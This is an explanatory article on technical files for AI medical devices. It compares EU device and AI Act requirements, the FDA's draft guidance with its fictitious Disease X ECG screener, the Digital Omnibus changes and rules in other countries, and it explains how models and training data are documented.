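# Technical documentation for AI medical devices: what it contains and how regulators and hospitals use it

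## What a technical file is and why AI devices need a different one

A technical file is the full set of documents that a manufacturer keeps to show that a medical device is safe, works as claimed and meets the law. European Union law uses the term "technical documentation" instead. Makers of pacemakers and X-ray machines have compiled such files for decades. An AI medical device is a medical device, often software alone, in which a trained model does some of the medical work. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised about 1,450 of them since 1995, most in radiology, cardiology and neurology. None of these appeared to use generative AI, the technology behind chatbots, and in August 2026 the FDA (2026) was still asking the public how it should assess devices that do.

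### When software is a medical device

*Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017) defines a medical device as any instrument, implant, software or other article that its manufacturer intends for a medical purpose in human beings, such as diagnosing, monitoring, predicting or treating disease, and that does not work mainly the way a drug does. Software qualifies when its manufacturer specifically intends it for one of those purposes. General-purpose and wellness software does not qualify, even if a hospital runs it.

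An app that alerts a watch's wearer to irregular heartbeats in order to detect an arrhythmia is a medical device, but a fitness app on the same watch is not. Both examples come from the Medical Device Coordination Group's *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software in Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2019), which representatives of the EU member states revised in June 2025. The guidance's test is whether the software does more with data than store, transmit or simply search it, whether it does so for the benefit of individual patients, and whether its purpose matches the legal definition. The manufacturer considers the potential for harm only afterwards, when working out the risk class.

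US law reaches a similar result through exclusions. Congress excluded software such as administrative systems, wellness apps and electronic patient records from the definition of a device. It also excluded some software that advises clinicians, provided they can independently review the basis for the advice. That condition would be hard to meet for many neural networks.

Both systems depend on the intended use, which is the manufacturer's statement of what the device does, which patients it is for, who will use it and in what setting. EU regulators take it from the label, the instructions, the clinical evaluation and promotional material, so a careless sales brochure can change a product's legal status. Fimea, the Finnish medicines agency, points out that the manufacturer is the first to judge whether its software is a device and which class it belongs in. A vague statement of intended use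 can put the product in the wrong class, and it makes it impossible to say which patients the developers should have tested the product on.

The risk class then determines who checks the device before sale. In the United States, the FDA checks devices, which it sorts into three classes from Class I (low risk) to Class III (high risk). Most AI devices fall in Class II and go through the 510(k) route, in which the maker shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market. A novel device of low or moderate risk can take the De Novo route instead. Class III devices need premarket approval, which requires the maker to provide clinical evidence.

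The EU sorts medical devices into classes I, IIa, IIb and III. Makers of most class I products declare conformity on their own. From class IIa upwards, the device is assessed by a notified body, a private organisation designated by an EU state. Rule 11 of the regulation places software that informs diagnosis or treatment in class IIa or higher. The class rises to IIb if a resulting decision could cause a serious deterioration in health or a surgical intervention, and to III if it could cause death or irreversible deterioration. Software can therefore be in a higher class than the hardware it works with. In one of the Medical Device Coordination Group's examples, a laser scanner for skin is in class IIa, while the software that analyses its images for melanoma is in class III. Hospitals that build devices for their own patients are exempt from some of these rules, on the reasoning that the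 devices meet needs that no equivalent product on the market can.

### The Disease X device

Manufacturers keep most of a real technical file confidential, so an invented product makes a better example. The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, describes what manufacturers should send the agency and ends with a worked example of fictitious software that screens for "Disease X".

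The software analyses a 10-second, 12-lead electrocardiogram (ECG), the heart trace that staff record through electrodes on a resting patient's chest and limbs. It accepts traces from four models of ECG machine, all of which sample each lead 500 times a second, so each recording contains about 60,000 numbers. A convolutional neural network, which slides small pattern detectors along a signal, uses those numbers to estimate how likely the patient is to have Disease X. The software then reports either that Disease X is present and the patient needs further evaluation, or that it is unlikely and the clinician should judge whether to look further. If the trace fails a quality check, the software shows an error message instead.

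It is intended for healthcare professionals to use as a screening aid for patients over 22, alongside their own judgement. They may not treat its result as a diagnosis. It is expected to be useful where heart imaging is not readily available.

The FDA defined Disease X as a thickening of the wall of the left ventricle, the heart's main pumping chamber, to at least 15 millimetres on an echocardiogram (an ultrasound scan of the heart). The hypothetical developers could therefore pair each ECG with an echocardiogram taken within 30 days to determine whether the patient had the disease. They trained the model on data from 30,000 patients in two hospital networks and tested it on data from 25,000 patients, about 5,000 from each of five US health systems.

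The device and its maker are both fictitious. In the United States, the maker uses the 510(k) route and compares the device with an earlier product that also screens heart traces for Disease X. In the EU, Rule 11 would put the device in at least class IIa, and a notified body could well argue for a higher class because a missed case may go untreated.

The guidance is not binding, and the FDA may still change it. Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that finishing it is among the agency's top priorities for fiscal 2027.

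### Four layers and their readers

The technical file is the bottom layer of a device's documentation. The manufacturer writes it and works from it, and in the EU the notified body examines it. The next layer is the marketing submission, the part of the material that the manufacturer sends to the FDA to get permission to sell the device. The FDA expects that much of this material may already exist in the manufacturer's quality-system records. For each topic, from the device description to cybersecurity, the agency explains why its reviewers need the information, what to include and where to put it. Details of the development data go under software documentation and details of the test data under performance testing, so a reviewer has to read both sections to check whether the two datasets overlap.

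The third layer, for hospitals and clinicians, is the instructions for use and other labelling. These sometimes come with a model card, a short structured summary of the model's purpose, data, performance and limits. The last layer, the public summary, is for everyone else. The FDA posts one on its website for most of its marketing authorisations. The agency has argued that these summaries should describe AI devices more fully, citing patients who said at a 2021 workshop that they were concerned about the use of AI in their care.

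The table shows how the layers differ by following one fact through them, where the 30,000 Disease X patients came from. The first row describes what a well-kept file would contain, and the lower three follow the FDA's recommendations.

| Document | Main readers | What it holds about the development patients |
|---|---|---|
| Technical file | Manufacturer, notified body | The underlying records: collection protocols, dataset versions, reasons for exclusions |
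| Marketing submission | FDA | Named sites, collection dates, the size of each subset, known limits of the data |
| Instructions and model card | Hospitals, clinicians | Sources, sites, sample size, demographics, the method for establishing the true diagnosis |
| Public summary | Anyone | Size, source and demographics, without trade secrets |

Regulators and notified bodies see less information about a device than its manufacturer has, and hospitals see less still. A hospital that buys the device cannot check most of what the FDA or the notified body saw, so it has to trust that someone reviewed it.

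### What a model changes

In conventional software, a programmer writes the rule. A program that calculates an insulin dose from blood sugar and body weight contains a formula that a reviewer can read, compare with the medical literature and test on difficult cases. The Disease X software instead runs a long series of multiplications and additions, with no written formula for thick heart walls, and the numbers that determine the result were learned from patient records. This is why the FDA calls the model "part of the mechanism of action" and wants a full account of the data behind it. Some models, such as small decision trees, remain readable. But the FDA accepts that a user might see every input, node and weight in a deep neural network and still not fully understand a recommendation.

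A model learns whatever in its training data goes along with the right answer, whether or not it is medically relevant. If the photographs of melanomas include a ruler and the photographs of harmless moles do not, a model can score well by detecting rulers. Similarly, if a hospital records its sickest cardiac patients on a single make of ECG machine, a model may treat that machine's electrical quirks as a sign of disease. The error would be hard to catch because the model would do well on any test with the same pattern in it, but the same code would do badly at a hospital that uses the machine for everyone.

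More mundane mismatches have the same effect. One hospital may record sex at birth under "sex" while another records the sex that patients report, and software that receives the wrong one gives no warning. Equipment and patients also change over the years, a process known as drift. This is why Michelle Tarver, the head of the FDA's device centre, says that developers must train every algorithm on data that reflect the patients it is for, as MedTech Dive reported. A technical file for a conventional device can concentrate on the product, but one for an AI device also has to describe the people, machines and hospitals behind the data, because they determine the conditions under which the test results hold.

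AI devices can also change through retraining. According to the Congressional Research Service, US regulators evaluate a device at one point in time and expect it to stay largely the same afterwards, whereas developers expect to change AI devices. A company can retrain the Disease X network on another year of patient data and, without changing any code, end up with a device that gives different answers. The old test results would then describe only the previous version. A manufacturer can ask the FDA to approve a list of future updates in advance through a predetermined change control plan.

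Some of these differences are a matter of degree, since ordinary software also gets updates and many blood tests work better in some populations than in others. The bigger difference is that nobody can find the rule an AI device follows by reading its program, so the documents about data and testing have to provide most of the evidence.

### Parameters, hyperparameters and three kinds of data

The numbers that training sets are the model's parameters. A very small model might compute

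score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b

where x₁ and x₂ are two measurements from a heart trace and w₁, w₂ and b are parameters. Training begins with arbitrary values. The computer calculates scores for patients whose diagnosis the developers know, measures the error with a formula called a loss function, and shifts each parameter a little in the direction that reduces the error:

new w = old w − η × (slope of the error with respect to w)

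Then it repeats the step many times. The symbol η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each shift. It is a hyperparameter, meaning that the developers choose it instead of finding it through training, as they do with the number of layers in a network or the number of passes through the data. If the learning rate is too high, training overshoots, and if it is too low, training is slow. A convolutional network is trained the same way, with thousands or millions of parameters.

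The file needs the model's parameters because they are the product itself, and a new set of them amounts to a new device. It also needs the hyperparameters, the settings used in training, because without them nobody could repeat the training or work out why a second attempt came out differently.

Developers need patient data for three purposes. They use training data to set the model's parameters and tuning data to choose among versions of it. For example, they might train twenty networks with different hyperparameters and keep the one that scores highest on the tuning patients. Even if all twenty were equally good, one would score highest on those patients by luck, and its score would overstate how well it can do elsewhere. To measure performance fairly, the developers therefore need test data from patients who influenced neither the model nor any decision about it.

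In the Disease X example, the 30,000 patients are split into 15,000 for training (50%), 6,000 for tuning (20%) and 9,000 for "tuning evaluation" (30%), an internal check that the FDA counts as part of development. The FDA's summary loosely describes the model as trained with 30,000 patients, though only half of them were used to set its parameters. The 25,000 patients from the five health systems are the test data.

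Machine-learning engineers commonly say "validation data" when they mean the data used to tune a model. The FDA uses "validation" to mean the final proof, which is objective evidence that "the particular requirements for a specific intended use can be consistently fulfilled". The EU's AI Act uses the word as the engineers do, and Fimea's description of the law's requirements for high-risk medical AI lists "training, validation and test data". A company that sells the Disease X software in both markets could therefore write "validation data" in its European file to mean 6,000 patients and in its American submission to mean 25,000 different ones.

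The FDA asks manufacturers not to use the word "validation" for training or tuning. Many engineers will still do so out of habit, so a phrase like "validated on 6,000 patients" can describe either an independent test or the step at which the developers chose between versions of the model. A reader can tell which is meant by asking whether data from those patients influenced any choice the developers made.

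## What regulators require in the file

EU law lists what a technical file must contain, and a manufacturer cannot legally sell a device if its file is incomplete. In the United States, most of the information the FDA wants about a model is still only recommended in draft guidance. Both systems start from general medical device rules written for ordinary products and have since added demands about data and training.

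### The EU device rules

The Medical Device Regulation, the EU law of 2017 that also defines what a medical device is, has two annexes on the file. (A sister regulation makes very similar demands for in vitro diagnostics, which are tests on samples such as blood.) Annex II deals mainly with the product and the evidence for it, in six parts:

1. A description of the device, including its intended purpose, users and patients, how it works, its risk class and the reason for that class, and any earlier or similar products.
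2. The label and the instructions for use.
3. Design and manufacturing information, detailed enough for a reader to understand the design stages, with a list of every site involved, suppliers included.
4. Proof that the device meets the regulation's general safety and performance requirements.
5. The benefit-risk analysis and the risk management records.
6. The results of tests and studies, with their protocols and methods of analysis, the clinical evaluation report and the plan for clinical follow-up.

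Manufacturers usually present the proof of safety and performance in a long table. For every requirement in the regulation, they state whether it applies, how they showed that the device meets it, which standards they followed and which document holds the evidence. A notified body that doubts a claim can use the table to find the test report.

For software, Annex II requires a description of the development process and a summary of all testing done before release, both in-house and in a real or simulated user environment. The tests must cover every hardware configuration and operating system that the instructions mention. For the Disease X software, the manufacturer would have to show that it works with all four models of ECG machine.

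Annex III covers surveillance after sale. The manufacturer needs a plan for collecting complaints, incident reports, published research and information about similar devices. The plan also has to set indicators and thresholds for reassessing whether the benefits still outweigh the risks. The manufacturer must keep the whole file available to the authorities for at least ten years after it places the last device on the market, or fifteen if the device is an implant.

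Neither annex mentions training data. The maker of the Disease X software would have to fully report its study of the 25,000 test patients, because that study is evidence of performance. It would have to describe the 30,000 development patients only in enough detail for a reader to understand the design, and companies will differ on how much detail that takes. The Medical Device Coordination Group and the EU's Artificial Intelligence Board acknowledge in their joint *FAQ on Interplay between MDR/IVDR and the AI Act* (2025) that the device rules "do not explicitly address risks specific to AI systems".

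The gap is narrower in practice than in the text, because notified bodies can ask about training data under the general requirements for sound software development and risk management, and many do. Team-NB, their European association, adopted a questionnaire on AI devices for this purpose in late 2024. The questionnaire is not legally binding, so manufacturers can dispute it.

### What the AI Act adds

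The AI Act, adopted in June 2024, is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Most of its requirements apply to "high-risk" systems. An AI system counts as high-risk if it is a medical device or a safety component of one, and the device rules require a notified body to assess the device.

According to the Medical Device Coordination Group, all devices in classes IIa, IIb and III meet the second condition, that a notified body must assess them. So do the few class I devices that are sterile, measure something or are reusable surgical instruments. Other class I devices do not meet it, and neither do devices that a hospital builds for its own patients. A hospital that trains its own ECG model for them therefore has no duty under this route to write the technical documentation that the AI Act requires, even if the model is as complicated as a commercial one.

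A product's device class determines its status under the AI Act, but high-risk status does not move the product into a higher device class. High-risk status has no levels, so the AI Act requires the same list of documents for a class IIa screening aid as for class III software whose errors could be fatal.

Annex IV of the EU AI Act lists what the technical documentation must contain. The longest of its nine points covers how the developers built the system. They must describe their methods and any pre-trained models or outside tools they used, the general logic of the algorithm, what they designed the system to optimise, and their main design choices and the assumptions behind them. They must also explain any trade-offs and state what computing resources they used.

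Annex IV also requires an account of the training data, which the device rules leave out. The manufacturer must say where the data came from and how they were obtained, selected, labelled and cleaned. It must also describe the data used for tuning and testing, and the metrics for accuracy, robustness and potentially discriminatory effects. Test reports must be dated and signed by a responsible person, which makes it harder to write the test plan after seeing the results.

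Other points cover the system's limits, its accuracy for specific groups of people, the human oversight it needs, the risk management system, changes over its lifetime, the standards the maker applied and the plan for monitoring the system after sale. Under the annex, the maker must also justify its choice of performance metrics. A maker that reports only overall accuracy for a rare disease would struggle to explain why that number is informative.

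Annex IV does not list hyperparameters. It requires a manufacturer to describe its "training methodologies and techniques" and its key design choices. A careful manufacturer would take this to include the learning rate and the number of passes through the data, but another could describe the network in two paragraphs and claim to have complied.

Several articles of the AI Act require further records, kept in the file or alongside it. Developers must test the system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds they defined beforehand. They must examine their data for biases that could harm health, affect fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and take measures to find and reduce them. The system must log events automatically while it runs, and Fimea explains that these logs support surveillance of the device and monitoring of risks to fundamental rights. The company's quality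 management system must cover at least thirteen listed aspects.

Fundamental rights are probably the least familiar part for a device company. Suppose the Disease X software missed more cases in one ethnic group than in others. A conventional risk analysis would count the missed cases and weigh the harm to those patients. Under the AI Act, the manufacturer would also have to treat the difference between the groups as a separate risk and document how it responded.

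Small companies get some relief, since the AI Act allows them to present the Annex IV material in a simplified form.

### One file for two laws

Under Article 11(2) of the EU AI Act, AI products covered by the device rules must have a single set of technical documentation containing all the information required by either law. This avoids two overlapping files that could become inconsistent over time. Article 8(2) also lets manufacturers incorporate the AI Act's testing, reporting and procedures into those they already have, which the Medical Device Coordination Group strongly encourages.

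For the Disease X software, much of the work would be organizing documents. The file would state the intended purpose once. The description of the training data would go with the design information from Annex II, and the metrics and signed test reports would go with the other performance evidence. The risk management records would also cover bias and fundamental rights, and one surveillance plan could serve both laws.

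The vocabulary is harder to merge. Annex II of the device rules uses "validation" much as the FDA does, for evidence that the finished product does its job, while in the AI Act "validation data" means the data used to tune the model. A combined file can use the word in both senses within a few pages, so defining it at the start would help.

The joint guidance is less practical than its title suggests. It confirms that the file should cover design choices, architecture, data, testing and risk, but it contains no template. On data, it mostly refers readers to guidelines that the European Commission, the EU's executive, had not yet written and to standards that the European standards bodies had not yet finished. It is not binding, and it predates this year's changes to the AI Act.

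Under the guidance, the maker follows the assessment procedure in the device rules. The notified body checks the file against the AI Act requirements as part of that procedure, so there is no separate one for the AI component.

The existing sampling rules also stay in place, so a notified body does not read every file before it issues a certificate. For class IIb, the law requires it to examine at least one representative device from each generic group. For class IIa, it samples from each category of devices, which is broader than a generic group. If the Disease X maker sold another class IIa product in the same category, the notified body could choose that product's file and reach the Disease X file only in a later round. A hospital could therefore buy the device before anyone other than the maker has read the description of its training data, even though the law requires the maker to write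 one.

### The Digital Omnibus and the new dates

The EU has delayed the AI Act's high-risk duties for medical devices by a year from the original date of 2 August 2027. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which made this change, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) explains that the delay is meant to ensure standards and other support are in place before the duties apply.

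The new compliance date for high-risk "stand-alone" systems, such as software for screening job applicants, is 2 December 2027. For AI in products already covered by EU product-safety law, it is 2 August 2028. The later date applies to the Disease X software because it is a medical device and so a regulated product, even though it runs on its own, without any hardware from its maker.

A device already on the market by then falls under the new duties only if its maker significantly changes the design afterwards. That helps companies with old, stable products, but a company that retrains its model in 2029 could find that it needs provenance records for data it collected ten years earlier.

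The Omnibus also narrowed the term "safety component". AI that only assists users, improves efficiency or automates a convenience no longer counts as high-risk just because it is part of a regulated device, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* describes this as a welcome way to exclude purely ancillary features. For example, AI that schedules a scanner's maintenance might no longer count as high-risk. The change would not help the Disease X software, because that software is itself the device.

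A company cannot compare a device's performance across ethnic groups without knowing patients' ethnicity, which EU privacy law treats as sensitive. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian communications regulator AKOS, describes a new Article 4a that gives companies a legal basis for processing such data to address bias, but only if this is strictly necessary and anonymised or synthetic data would not be enough.

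Lawmakers extended some of the AI Act's concessions for small firms to slightly larger ones. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the law, shows "small mid-cap enterprises" added alongside small and medium-sized companies as firms the act is meant to support.

A recital in the European Union's *Regulation 2026/1744* (2026), the Omnibus, states that the Commission will be able to limit specific AI Act duties where a product law already protects health, safety or fundamental rights to an equivalent level. This may be the most important provision for device makers, but it has no effect until the Commission adopts delegated acts, which are detailed rules made under powers from Parliament and the Council, the body of member-state governments. Until then, manufacturers have to satisfy both the AI Act and the product law.

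### The dispute over double regulation

The most contested question about devices in the Omnibus negotiations was whether they should fall under both laws, and it is still open.

Annex I of the AI Act lists product laws in two sections. Makers of products under a Section A law must meet the Act's high-risk duties directly. Section B covers products such as cars and aircraft, and very little of the Act applies to them directly. Instead, the Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new rules under those product laws. Medical devices are in Section A, and their manufacturers want them moved to Section B.

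The European Commission proposed that move in December 2025 as part of a wider revision of the device rules, in its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025). The law firm Gleiss Lutz expects that under the proposal, the AI Act would apply to medical devices only to a very limited extent. The Commission expects the revision to save €3.3 billion a year, including €2.4 billion in administrative costs, according to the European Parliament's *Simplifying and reducing the burden of the rules on medical devices* (2025). Those figures cover the whole revision, most of which is unrelated to AI.

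Parliament then tried to make the same move sooner. On 26 March 2026 it voted by a large majority to do so through the Omnibus, Medical Device Network reported. The Council did not agree. The negotiators' agreement of 7 May left medical devices in Section A, while industrial machinery won an exemption after sustained pressure from Germany. "This is not the outcome MedTech Europe sought," the industry's trade association wrote in *AI Act deal lands* (2026).

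MedTech Europe had set out its case a few weeks earlier in *Smarter regulation, not deregulation*. One of its examples is a company that develops pathology software for detecting cancer. Under the device rules, the company already has to demonstrate clinical validity, manage safety over the product's life and monitor its performance after sale. The association argues that a separate pathway for the AI component would repeat all this without adding a meaningful safety check. Its other example is a continuous glucose monitor, in which the risk from the AI is inseparable from the risk of the device. The association denies that it wants weaker oversight and points out that Parliament's version moved the high-risk requirements for devices into the device rules rather than deleting them.

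Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) criticises that step. The organisation, which campaigns on access to medicines and patient safety, argues that devices would keep the "high-risk" label but lose the meaningful duties that go with it. The replacement duties would depend on delegated acts and standards that do not exist yet, with no guarantee of when they would arrive or how much they would cover, and hospitals would keep using the devices in the meantime.

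The German Medical Association (2026) doubts that the Commission's proposal would protect patients as well as the AI Act does. The Act requires "deployers", the organisations that use a system, such as hospitals, to assign people to oversee it, control the data they feed into it, monitor it and report incidents. The proposal would let the Commission add AI requirements to the safety and performance requirements for devices, but those bind manufacturers rather than deployers. The association wants lawmakers either to drop the change or to write the high-risk duties into the device regulation itself.

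The AI Act and the device law only partly duplicate each other's requirements for the technical file. Both cover clinical evidence, risk management and surveillance, but the AI Act also requires manufacturers to describe the origin of their training data, which Annexes II and III of the device law never required. The term "separate pathway" also exaggerates the difference, since the AI Act uses the device procedure and calls for a single file. The industry has a better argument about interpretation, because two laws mean two sets of definitions, standards and official guidance, and notified bodies have to be competent in both.

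The critics' argument has a similar weakness. Devices moved to Section B would still be regulated, and the file would hardly change if the Commission promptly wrote the Annex IV items into the device rules. A lot therefore depends on how soon the Commission acts. Gilbert, a commentator quoted by Medical Device Network, supports bringing the AI requirements into the device rules but expects a "disorderly transition" before the benefits appear.

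Member governments are divided too. The Council of the EU's *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026), a progress report from June, records that several support limiting how the AI Act applies to devices. Some want to complement the Commission's proposed powers to set AI requirements. Governments also questioned several other powers the proposal would give the Commission to change requirements by delegated act, the mechanism the AI plan depends on.

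On 3 December 2026 Parliament's public health committee adopted its position on the revision. It largely kept the Commission's proposal, with some changes, according to *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*, a report from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. The position seems to keep the AI change. On the day of the vote TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing companies, warned that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. Its members include companies that earn money from those checks, which MedTech Europe's members pay for.

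The full Parliament plans to vote in early 2027 and must then agree a text with the Council. Devices could therefore leave Section A before the high-risk duties apply to them. A manufacturer preparing a file today does not know which law will govern its description of the training data in August 2028. Omitting the description for that reason would be unwise, because notified bodies and the FDA already ask for much of it.

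### The FDA's draft guidance

The FDA's draft guidance of January 2025, the source of the Disease X example, is the closest American counterpart to Annex IV. It follows the device from design to use, and its main sections cover:

- the device description, the user interface and the labelling
- risk assessment
- data management
- the model and its development
- validation, meaning the final proof of performance
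- performance monitoring after release
- cybersecurity
- the public summary

Six appendices follow, including a table of the recommended documents, advice on designing for transparency and an example of a model card.

The draft spends about six pages on data management and about two on the model. The agency wants to know how a network is built, but it asks in more detail which patients the data came from and whether the test set was independent. The draft is more explicit than Annex IV on one point, listing training hyperparameters among the details to include.

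The FDA's guidance on AI devices does not list all the documentation a manufacturer needs. It refers manufacturers to other FDA guidance, especially a 2023 document on software in marketing submissions, which sets two levels of detail. "Basic" documentation is enough for most software, while "enhanced" documentation is for devices whose failure could pose a probable risk of death or serious injury. The maker of an AI device has to work with both documents, and often with a third for its particular technology, such as quantitative imaging.

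As in all FDA guidance, "should" in the draft indicates a recommendation, and a company may choose another approach if it satisfies the law. The draft is labeled "not for implementation", so it does not represent the FDA's settled view. It was still a draft in July 2026. FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* placed the final version on its B-list, for documents the agency will publish if resources allow. The final version then became a top priority for fiscal 2027.

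Still, a company that ignores the draft takes a risk. FDA reviewers can pause the review of an application to ask for more information, and the draft shows what they are likely to ask. The FDA says it based the recommendations on its experience reviewing AI devices. A manufacturer with no record of where its data came from would probably have to reconstruct one in the middle of a review.

American law imposes binding but general duties. Manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries and keep design and quality records. Since February 2026, the FDA's rule on those records has incorporated ISO 13485, the international standard that European device makers commonly follow. None of these rules specifically requires a company to describe its training data.

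### How the US routes differ

The draft covers all the main routes to market, but the legal question behind a submission and the importance of each document depend on the route.

In a 510(k), the older device that the manufacturer compares its product with does not need to contain AI. The FDA can accept an AI device as equivalent to a conventional one with the same intended use, provided, among other things, that the AI raises no different questions of safety and effectiveness. Because the decision depends heavily on this comparison, the maker of the Disease X software has to set out how its inputs, outputs, patients and performance compare with those of the older ECG product. If the older product has little documentation, the reviewer will learn less from the comparison and have to rely mostly on the new device's own test results.

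A manufacturer files a De Novo request when there is no earlier device to compare its product with. The manufacturer identifies the risks of the new type of product and proposes how to control them. If the FDA agrees, it creates a new device category with "special controls", which bind every later product in that category. Through these controls, AI documentation can become a legal requirement in the United States without any general AI rule.

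Software that diagnoses eye disease from photographs of the retina has binding documentation duties that AI devices in other categories may not have. The category dates from 2018, when the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which detects diabetic eye disease, through De Novo. Later makers of such software have to characterise the algorithm's technical parameters fully, explain how camera hardware affects performance, and report clinical results such as sensitivity and specificity (the shares of sick and healthy people, respectively, that the software classifies correctly). They also need a protocol for deciding which changes could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

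The FDA requires the most for premarket approval, the route for Class III devices. The manufacturer must provide valid scientific evidence that the device itself is safe and effective, with full reports of its laboratory and clinical studies and a description of how it makes the product. It cannot rely on equivalence to an older device. The FDA can attach conditions to the approval, such as a further study or regular reports, and can use these conditions to make a plan for monitoring the model mandatory.

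### International principles and other countries

Regulators elsewhere tend to agree on what a good file contains and to differ on how firmly they insist on it.

In January 2025, the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), where regulators from the United States, the EU, China, Japan and elsewhere coordinate their rules, published ten principles of good machine learning practice. They build on a list that the American, Canadian and British regulators wrote in 2021. Under these principles, developers should keep training data independent of test data, choose a suitable reference standard, test how clinicians and the model perform together, and monitor the model after release. Each principle is only a few sentences long and none prescribes documents, but an outsider could hardly check whether a company had followed them without documentation like that required by Annex IV.

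The World Health Organization's *Regulatory considerations on artificial intelligence for health* (2023) advises developers to specify the intended medical purpose in advance and to document their datasets, reference standards, parameters, metrics and updates, along with any departures from the original plan. Few other lists mention these departures, though a reviewer can learn a lot from them. A company that changed its main performance measure halfway through a study may have had a good reason, and the file should explain it. The WHO cannot enforce this advice, which it wrote mainly for governments that are still developing their rules.

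The closest match to the FDA's draft is the guidance that Health Canada, the federal health department, published in February 2025 for machine learning devices in all but its lowest risk class. It covers data selection, training, testing, clinical validation, transparency and monitoring. Health Canada also expects manufacturers to state plainly in the application that the device uses machine learning. Unlike the FDA's draft, the guidance is final, but neither document is law.

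China has had detailed expectations for longer. In 2022 its Center for Medical Device Evaluation, which reviews applications for the national regulator, issued a guideline that describes an "algorithm research report". The report covers the algorithm's structure, its risks, the collection and labelling of data, training, testing and traceability. The manufacturer is also supposed to show that training was sufficient, for example with a curve of performance against the amount of training data. If performance is still rising at the full amount of data, the developers probably needed data from more patients. Makers of imported devices have to consider whether differences between Chinese and foreign patients or medical practice affect the results. The guideline is formally advisory, but a company that departs from it has to justify its alternative to the Center.

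South Korea has come closest to a dedicated law for AI medical devices. Its regulator issued its first guideline on them in 2017, and the Digital Medical Products Act, which covers medical software including AI, took effect in January 2025. That same month, the regulator published a guideline for devices that use generative AI, while the FDA is still collecting views on the subject. A general AI law followed in January 2026 and lists medical devices among its "high-impact" uses, so Korean manufacturers now also face overlapping laws.

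Japan's authorities have published review criteria for particular kinds of product, such as software that helps interpret medical images, rather than a single list like Annex IV. Since 2020, Japanese law has let manufacturers get planned changes approved in advance.

The United Kingdom's device regulations date from 2002, derive from older EU directives, and contain no AI-specific list of documents. Britain accepts many devices that carry the EU's CE mark, so a file written for a notified body can often be used there too. In September 2025 the British regulator set up a national commission to advise on new rules for AI in healthcare.

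The table compares five items that matter for an AI device. "Recommended" means the item appears in guidance that a manufacturer may depart from if it can justify another approach.

| Item in the file | EU device rules, now | EU AI Act, from August 2028 | US, FDA draft guidance | China, 2022 guideline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperparameters | Absent | Not named; training methods and key design choices required | Recommended | Recommended as part of the training and tuning method |
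| Data provenance | Required for clinical evidence, absent for training data | Required | Recommended | Recommended |
| Test criteria | Required: study protocols and methods of analysis | Required: metrics and thresholds set in advance | Recommended | Recommended |
| Bias | Not named; clinical data must represent the intended patients | Required | Recommended | Recommended |
| Monitoring plan | Required | Required | Recommended where monitoring helps to control a risk; can become a binding condition | Required in general form by device law |

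## Describing the model: design, training settings and outside components

A model description covers the finished network and how its developers trained it. In its draft guidance, the FDA asks for both, separately for each model in a device, and suggests a diagram when several models combine to produce one result. FDA reviewers use the description to look for likely weaknesses and sources of bias, and to decide what the performance tests should cover.

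### The finished model

The Disease X network takes 5,000 numbers from each of 12 leads, recorded on one of four models of ECG machine. A precise list of inputs helps a reviewer see where the device could fail. For example, a fifth machine might sample only 250 times a second and deliver 2,500 numbers per lead. If the software read them as 500 a second, every heart rate would appear doubled. The manufacturer should also state whether data arrive automatically or someone types them in, since people make typing errors. The file also has to describe both the score the network produces and the message, which is all the clinician sees.

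The architecture is the arrangement of the network's layers, and it limits what the model can detect. A network that processes only a fifth of a second of signal at a time could learn the shape of a heartbeat but not the rhythm across several beats. The network's size also matters. Only 3,000 of the 15,000 Disease X training patients had the disease, and a network with tens of millions of parameters could memorise them. A reviewer who sees a large network and a small dataset knows to ask how the developers dealt with the risk of memorisation.

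Features are the measurements a model uses to produce its result. In simpler models the developers choose them, for instance the height of a particular wave, and the FDA wants to know how they made the choice. A reviewer can then spot a feature that reflects the hospital more than the patient, such as the ward where staff recorded the trace. A convolutional network derives its own features from the raw signal, so the entry on features will be short and the reviewer will learn little from it.

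The loss function, the formula for the model's error, shows which mistakes the developers most wanted to avoid. In the Disease X data 20% of patients are sick, so a model that called everyone healthy would be right 80% of the time. Developers often correct for this by giving sick patients extra weight. With a weight of 4, the sick and healthy groups count equally, but the weighting also inflates the scores:

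odds according to the model = weight × true odds

Suppose the training loss weights diseased cases four times as heavily as healthy ones. A patient with a true 20% chance of disease has odds of 1:4, which the weighting changes to 1:1, so the model gives a score of 50%. A reviewer who finds a weighted loss should therefore check whether the developers corrected the scores afterwards.

Pre-processing is what the software does to the data before the model receives them, such as filtering out electrical noise. It can also remove the medical signal. For example, doctors have long treated unusually tall waves on an ECG as a possible sign of a thick heart wall. If the Disease X developers rescaled every trace to the same height, a common step in machine learning, the rescaling would remove that sign. The FDA also asks about data augmentation, in which developers add altered or synthetic examples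 to the training data, and about post-processing, which turns the score into the message on the screen.

The software also needs rules for rejecting bad inputs. The FDA wants developers to list the criteria, including those for any check that uses AI or comes from another company, and to explain how they suit the intended patients. Suppose the Disease X software rejects noisy traces, and patients with a tremor tend to produce them. The accuracy figures might look excellent because they leave out patients the software gave no answer for.

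### The training record

The FDA's list for training begins with the optimisation method (the procedure for adjusting the model's parameters) and the type of learning. In supervised learning, developers give the model the right answer for each patient. In federated learning, several hospitals keep their own data and share only updates to the model. The list also includes hyperparameters such as the learning rate, which reveal very little unless their values are unusual, in which case they are worth asking about.

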